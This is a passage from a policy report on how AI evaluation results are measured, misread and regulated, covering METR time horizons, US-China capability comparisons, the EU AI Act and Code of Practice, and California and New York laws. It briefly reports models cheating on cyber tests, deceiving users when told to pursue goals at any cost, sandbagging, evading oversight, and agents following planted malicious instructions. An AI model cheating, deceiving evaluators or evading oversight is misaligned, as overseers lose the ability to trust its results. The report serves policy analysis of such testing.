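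Which success rate to use should depend on the law. A criminal can retry a failed break-in, but an employer replacing staff on critical work may need a success rate of 98% or more. A METR author warns that nobody can use the current tasks to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because the estimate would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

The headline figure is also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

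Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that leading models' horizons rose from one to four hours in 2025, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. A later version of the suite had 228 tasks, but only five would take a person 16 hours or longer. Excluding METR's public tasks cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

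The statistical method can affect a score as much as the choice of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. It also found that if Opus 4.6 had done better and succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks.

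In January 2026, a careful official could have said that Opus 4.5 had about an even chance of completing software and research tasks that take a skilled person somewhere between 2 and 20 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes close to this by giving a success rate. It reports that models can complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

The long-run trend is more reliable than any one model's figure, because an error of a few hours matters little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours. METR's author still stands by the finding that horizons double every six to seven months over the long run. But the trend covers mostly software and research tasks, and he reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects to reading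 the original study as a prediction that AI could automate much of the economy within five years.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) announced the update in November, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models designed evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

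### How far behind is China?

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, he then posted that DeepSeek's weaknesses in hacking and software engineering showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

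The scores support the comparison, at least for the models CAISI tested, which did not include DeepSeek's newest. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. But being bad at hacking doesn't make a model dangerous to rely on. CAISI's security tests provided better evidence for Lutnick's warning. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Those results justify caution about using these DeepSeek models as agents, but CAISI had not tested "foreign AI" in general. In July 2026, CAISI found that none of the public attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai.

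Officials have also used the evaluation for a more modest purpose. In June 2026, US Senator Budd cited it in a letter arguing for more capacity to evaluate AI (Budd, 2026). That argument requires only that the tests were informative.

CAISI's later reports express the gap in months. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Other testers gave different figures for the same model:

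| Source of the estimate | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own choice of benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | A simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, weighted equally | About 8 months |

DeepSeek's figure comes from its technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI's figures come from its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July.

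The estimates differ partly because the model was nearly level with American ones in some fields and far behind in others. It matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics contest, but CAISI estimated that it solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5.5's 71%. Giving mathematics more weight would shorten the estimated lag. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against picking the ones that favour American models. But it also capped each hacking attempt at one million weighted tokens, and a larger budget might change the estimated lag.

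The choice of tests also affects the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening while an independent index shows it holding steady. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, but the two could also differ because they use different mixes of benchmarks.

AISI reported in July that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking, and warned readers not to infer anything about other abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentioned in its text that the finding covered only hacking, but left this out of the headline. The omission matters because the lag can be longer when other abilities are counted. In the same month, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American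 model from February at hacking but only one from December overall.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September in one index of general ability, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Even a model near the top of a general index can be weak in one field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

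### When a weak score sounds safe

A low score or a long lag can also make people complacent. In a November joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that people could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in fields such as cybersecurity. An American developer had reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

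Five months is close to six, so the mistake was the word "safely" rather than the number. A lag measures the distance between two models, not how dangerous the weaker one is. A model six months behind a harmless one is also harmless, but once the leading model is dangerous, six months is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download something similar. AISI interprets its own figure as time to prepare.

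CAISI's July results were easy to misread in the same way. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the possible goals on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It also refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks without malicious wording. These results are for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai released its next model in August.

The House committees' evidence has weaknesses. Some of it comes from the American developer, which competes with Zhipu, although NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks using a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much the model contributed. If it contributed a lot, a developer that Lutnick had described as "trailing far behind" had already built a model capable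 of helping an attacker breach banks.

### Who gains from a misreading?

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, that incentives favour dramatic results. Frightening abilities attract journalists, and developers benefit too, because a model that could help with a cyberattack also sounds powerful. A finding that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as a finding of 50%, so evaluators gain little by carefully measuring how often a behaviour occurs.

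Leicht also describes a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. If a model deceives its users after testers tell it to pursue a goal at any cost, worried readers can cite the result as evidence that the model is deceptive, and sceptics can cite it as evidence that the model followed instructions. He adds that if evaluators keep publishing alarming findings and developers release the models anyway, people learn to ignore the findings.

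His argument explains why people exaggerate danger, but officials can have other motives. Lutnick's statement credited the President's AI plan with making the evaluation possible, and a finding of American dominance suited that message. In July 2026 the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone in that debate who cited a figure for how far China lags had a reason to prefer one of the available figures over the others.

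Some over-reading happens simply because short summaries leave out the uncertainty. In November METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised this as "twice as quickly as last year". The commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's own system card had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The interval shows that the two estimates are compatible, but a reader who doesn't see it might conclude that the pace had jumped in six weeks or that Anthropic had been wrong.

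Evaluators can make scores harder to misread. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei (2025) describes how his team at RAND writes for officials who may have one minute to read a page. The team tests many models on many benchmarks so that officials see the whole field, not just a comparison of two products. Wei wants evaluators to connect each number to a specific way harm could happen, a risk threshold and an action a policymaker could take. A fixed threshold also helps officials notice when many small increases have added up to a large one.

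Wei also advises evaluators to test for abilities that would prompt policymakers to act if a model showed them. This is sensible for a team with a limited budget, but it could reinforce the bias towards dramatic results that Leicht describes. Evaluators can reduce that bias by committing in advance to publish dull results too.

### Questions to ask about a score

A legislator's staff can do some of this checking themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 papers on evaluation and proposes a standard form for the context that readers need. The form covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

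The researchers then scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (thorough). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were selected and paid. These scores measure disclosure, so a bad test could score well if it was thoroughly documented.

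Their form and the cases above suggest seven questions:

1. What tasks did the model attempt, and how often did it succeed?
2. Which people or models is the claim comparing it with?
3. How far could chance, or a different set of tasks, move the result?
4. Who chose and ran the test, and what did they stand to gain?
5. What tools, computing budget and safeguards did the model have?
6. What else has to be true for the score to support the claim?
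7. What would make the result out of date?

Developers make many such claims in system cards and launch posts. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI's re-test helps answer the questions.

The claim concerned standard coding benchmarks that Z.ai, the model's seller, had selected. CAISI used PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Based on the standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 31 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also unlikely to be due to a flawed setup, because CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two other benchmarks.

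CAISI's result needs the same scrutiny, because CAISI works for a government that competes with China and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI also tested Opus 4.8 with some safeguards off, a version that ordinary customers could not use. PortBench covers one kind of programming, so the gap may not be as large in other coding work. GLM-5.2 trailed by about 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, whose flaws OpenAI had already documented.

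CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding at its release, but CAISI's tests do not support ranking it equal to Opus 4.8. Z.ai had reported nothing on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so a regulator could not have used its claim to judge whether the model was safe to release. The comparison stayed current for about two months, until Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

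## What do current laws and codes require developers to test?

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, it could publish the model's coding scores without publishing any for hacking. Laws on testing limit that freedom, but those now in force still let developers make most of the decisions about what to test and how.

### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest model-testing duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the provider can argue otherwise.

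The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is how the model performs on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. Others include its size, its training data and how many people use it. A test result can therefore help bring a model under the Act, but no score does so automatically.

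The definition compares models with each other, not with a fixed level of danger. Under a literal reading, a model slightly behind the most advanced ones lacks high-impact capabilities even if it could help a criminal attack a hospital. The computing threshold probably covers most such models, but it could miss a small one trained unusually efficiently.

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. The Act names no benchmark, sample size or pass mark. The requirements that methods be standardised and state of the art can conflict, because a method becomes standard only after many people have used it, and by then it may be out of date. For example, SWE-bench Verified was the standard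 coding test until OpenAI's audit.

The duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission can now enforce it for models released since then, but cannot enforce it for older ones until August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

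### Who follows the EU Code?

Most of the missing detail is in the EU Code, published as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though the Code states that it isn't conclusive evidence. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, but can choose another way to show that they do.

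Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or critical infrastructure. They must complete a full assessment before releasing a model. During development, they can run lighter tests that don't have to meet the same standard.

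### The Code's standard for a good test

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary gives examples of how a developer might show each one, and many of them address problems that earlier sections described:

| Problem | Example of evidence in the Code |
|---|---|
| Results that depend on chance | Large enough samples, with measures of statistical significance and power |
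| Contamination | Keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings |
| Prompt sensitivity | Repeating the test under different conditions, including different prompts |
| Unreliable human graders | Hiding information that could bias them, or reporting how often they agree |
| Cheating and scoring errors | Detailed inspection of transcripts |
| Unrealistic tests | Documenting how the test environment differs from the real world |

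This is a good list, but developers don't have to follow any particular item on it. The Code also never mentions construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A hacking benchmark could give accurate, repeatable results and still measure the wrong skill. The closest safeguard is a general requirement that methods be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk".

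Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. The standard should therefore rise as methods improve.

The Code then requires testers to be at least as able to elicit the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also test the model as customers are likely to use it, with at least equivalent tools and harnesses. If OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra with features that keep its reasoning, testing it only in a harness that discards that reasoning would be hard to justify under this second requirement.

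The developer writes the misuse scenarios, so the first minimum depends on who the developer thinks might misuse the model. A developer that considers only amateurs only has to match amateurs, although the state-of-the-art duty still applies. The first minimum also helps little with loss of control, where the model may cause harm without any human misusing it.

Testers also need enough time, computing power and access. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Apollo had three days to test Astra. That doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are an example and other testers also examined Astra, but the gap is large enough for a regulator to ask about.

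The developer also decides what result would be too dangerous. It must define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level the model has not reached, and add a safety margin in case testing fails to reveal everything the model can do. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Code does require signatories to justify their risk levels, so this objection applies less to those levels than to the many smaller choices made during testing.

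Because of this freedom, two developers could both follow the Code and still give the regulator results that it cannot compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' biological evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats.

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the results with human performance where that makes sense. This is much more than most system cards contain.

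The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops it from picking flattering transcripts, but five can easily miss a problem. If something goes wrong in a share p of attempts, the chance that five samples include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of attempts. At that rate, five samples would include at least one case of cheating only 53% of the time. If a problem occurred in 5% of attempts, five samples would include it 23% of the time, and the AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The Office can ask for more samples, and should probably do so routinely for the evaluations that matter most to a release.

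The report is normally due by the day of release. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later, but must provide an interim report in the meantime explaining why it judges the risks acceptable. The interim report need not contain the detailed test results, so the Office could be unable to check that explanation for three weeks while people are already using the model. The public receives only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

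Measure 7.6 requires a new report when something seriously undermines the original justification. Examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. A developer that makes such a change itself must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. Developers must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

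This is one of the Code's best features, because a model's score can rise sharply after release when someone builds a better harness. How well it works depends on whether developers notice such gains. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that monitoring a model can include studying how people actually use it.

### The "similarly safe" exemption

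Appendix 2.2 eases some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. The aim is reasonable, since a developer releasing a smaller version of an existing model should not have to repeat everything. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause" that helps keep the Code focused on the most advanced models.

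The exemption mainly removes outside scrutiny. For the risk in question, the developer doesn't have to get independent evaluators to test the model before release or give them free access to it afterwards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, and the developer can skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies on every risk. It must still run its own evaluations to the full standard and send the AI Office a report that includes an explanation of why the model qualifies.

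The comparison has four conditions:

1. The older model must count as a "safe reference model". The developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It must also either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment that the AI Office has received.
2. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
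3. The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
4. There must be no known difference between the models, such as in their abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

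The exemption from independent evaluation depends on more than a few benchmark scores. If the developer's own full tests show that the new model is much better at hacking, the model fails the fourth condition whatever its scores. The weakness is that the developer judges all four conditions itself. If its team doesn't elicit the new model's full capabilities, it won't know about the improvement, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators most likely to find it.

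The benchmarks are a poor substitute for those outsiders. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about evading human oversight in the six popular benchmarks they studied, so equal scores on those benchmarks would provide almost no evidence about loss of control. The Code requires relevant, state-of-the-art benchmarks, but a light-weight one may not exist for some risks.

The third condition is also hard to apply because scores vary by chance. Suppose two equally capable models are tested on ten independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, each model has an even chance of scoring higher on any one of them, so the new model has about a one in 1,000 chance (0.5¹⁰) of not scoring higher on any of the ten. Unless the clause allows some margin, it would exclude most of the models it is meant for.

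But with a margin wide enough to allow for chance, a tester can miss a real increase. If both models solve 18 of 100 practice break-ins, on separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 11 percentage points either way, so the new model could be noticeably better at breaking in. To narrow the interval to one point either way, the tester would need more than 11,000 tasks for each model, though fewer if both models attempted the same ones.

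The Code requires developers to account for such uncertainty by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This makes the exemption harder to get, whereas the margin of error makes it easier. On a strict reading, the developer would have to show that the new model is probably no better than the reference model. In the example, the new model could solve at most 8 of the 100 tasks, compared with the reference model's 18. On a loose reading, equal scores would be enough. The Code gives no number for either margin, so the AI Office's interpretation will largely determine how many models are exempt from independent testing.

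Exemptions could make things worse if each exempt model became the reference for the next, because five gains of two points would add up to ten. The Code seems to prevent this, since a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment and an exempt model counts as having skipped parts of it. It would be safer for the Code to state explicitly that an exempt model cannot serve as a reference.

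Models released before July 2025 raise a different problem, because they can serve as references without being assessed under the Code. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with precautionary safeguards, is one possible reference. A new model with the same scores but weaker safeguards should fail the fourth condition. Even so, a model's release before the Code is not evidence that it is safe.

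### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

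The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. The office titled each letter "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thinks they were less simple than the title suggests. If the answers are insufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of the model.

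According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent incidents by November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

The same newsletter describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims. The Commission has begun building that capacity. It is preparing its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has asked experts for advice on evaluations that place testers inside companies.

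### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

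When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or how well to run them. If a developer promised only a virology question set in its framework, it could comply by running that set and reporting the result honestly. A developer that promised more would take on more legal risk, which gives companies a reason to write cautious, vague frameworks. The frameworks are public, though, so critics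 and competitors can at least see how little a company has promised.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's approach. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

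The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about testing. It required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The recording requirement would have addressed a basic weakness of disclosure laws, since readers of a test summary usually cannot tell whether the test was any good.

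### Federal testing and voluntary promises

A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the federal government a much stronger role. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

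The bill would require government testers to use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks they expect in the real world. The EU Code has a similar rule about matching the methods of misuse actors. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after an alarming result. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress within about a year.

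President Trump's June 2026 executive order on early access to models has less legal force than a statute would. An executive order directs federal agencies, which cannot make a company hand over a model before release unless an existing law gives them that power.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own testing procedures.

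In November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, made promises in Paris that deal more directly with testing. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The accompanying *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, describes protecting citizens as a collective responsibility. The directory could still be useful if companies included enough detail for readers to compare results.

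### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must test | Required standard | Who receives the results | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, including through adversarial testing | Standardised, state-of-the-art methods | The AI Office, on request | Commission evaluation, restrictions, recall or fines |
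| EU Code | Providers of such models that sign | Four named risks and any others they identify | Valid, reproducible tests with state-of-the-art elicitation | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | No release unless the developer judges the risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, as their own framework describes | Their own framework | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
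| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, much as in California | Much as in California | Their own framework | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | Whatever the federal programme tests | Methods at least as strong as expected attacks | The Department of Energy and the developer | At least $1 million a day for release without taking part |
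| White House accord | Six companies | No specific test | Internal controls and an external auditor | The auditor and a board committee | Nothing enforceable |
| Paris commitments | Seven companies | Malicious use and loss of control | None announced | A public directory, if not sensitive | No penalties announced |

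## How should a law say what to test and how well?

Whoever drafts a testing requirement has to decide which developers it covers, what they must test for, how hard they must try and what they must disclose. California's SB 53 defines precisely which developers it covers but lets them decide most of the rest.

### Which developers should it cover?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, describes four things on which legislators can base a threshold: the developer, such as its revenue or number of staff; the resources used to build the model, usually measured in training compute (the number of calculations used to train it); the model's measured ability; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. The report advises legislators to start with the kind of threshold that matches the law's purpose. For a law about dangerous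 abilities, that would be measured ability.

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. A law that requires precautions during training therefore can't make them depend on a test result. A trigger based on a model's abilities is also circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires its developer to test it.

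Compute avoids both problems, and a regulator can check the figure with simple arithmetic:

training compute = chips × calculations per second × share of full speed × seconds

For example, 30,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, do about 10²⁶ calculations, which is California's threshold. A regulator could check a developer's reported total against invoices for the chips and electricity. In practice, regulators rely on the developer's figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, including the EU and the US, and finds that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

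Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a first filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them simple but imprecise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that thresholds keep the burden small because only a few companies can train the largest models, and they do so only once or twice a year.

That argument gets weaker over time if the threshold stays fixed. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold about every 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ calculations by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A small regulator would struggle to examine them all. But raising the threshold just because leading models now use more compute would be a mistake if the models it exempted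 were still dangerous.

A fixed threshold can also cover too little over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions two of these ways, better data and more efficient algorithms. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a developer could then build an equally dangerous model well below California's threshold. Researchers can adjust for this by using "effective compute", which counts gains in efficiency as extra calculations. But they have to test models to measure those gains, so the adjusted figure is harder to check.

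Developers can also get around a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to reach leading ability while staying below the threshold: training a smaller model further, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers.

Training compute already seems to be becoming less useful as a threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that only three models had used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three date from 2025, and developers had released much stronger models since. Either those newer models used less training compute or outsiders could not tell how much they used, and both possibilities are problems for a threshold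 that nobody independently checks.

A revenue threshold is easy to verify and protects small companies, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a developer's models are. SB 53 uses revenue to decide how much a covered developer must do. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on its model, whatever its revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would escape the heavier duties, such as publishing a risk framework.

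Some legislators have tried to cover cheap models too. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for models in the past year. CSIS thinks the aim was to catch models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. The Governor of California (2024) vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, objecting that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He also warned, in a passage CSIS quotes, that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones.

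The best answer to both objections is to use compute to identify most of the models that need testing, and to let a regulator add others whose measured abilities are worrying, as the European Commission can. California considered letting its attorney general change by regulation which developers SB 53 covers. An analysis for the California Assembly records that legislators removed that power, and the state's technology department instead makes recommendations to them every year. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but it may be too slow, because OpenAI went from its first precautionary "High" rating for hacking to its first "Critical" one in about seven months.

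### Should the law name a test?

If a statute names a benchmark, developers know which test to run and the regulator can compare their scores. But OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it, and few legislatures could amend a statute that quickly. If the named test is public, developers also know what to train for.

A legislature could avoid some of this by naming a testing programme and letting the programme change its questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a testing programme that keeps its test data hidden from models until testing. It will initially focus on models that handle images as well as text, so a law on weapons or hacking could not rely on it yet.

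A law can also describe the risk and let developers choose the test. A description such as "helping a novice make a biological weapon" stays relevant when benchmarks change, but a developer can choose an easy test. The EU Code makes this harder by requiring "state of the art" methods, but developers and regulators can't be sure which methods qualify until someone rules on it, especially where experts disagree.

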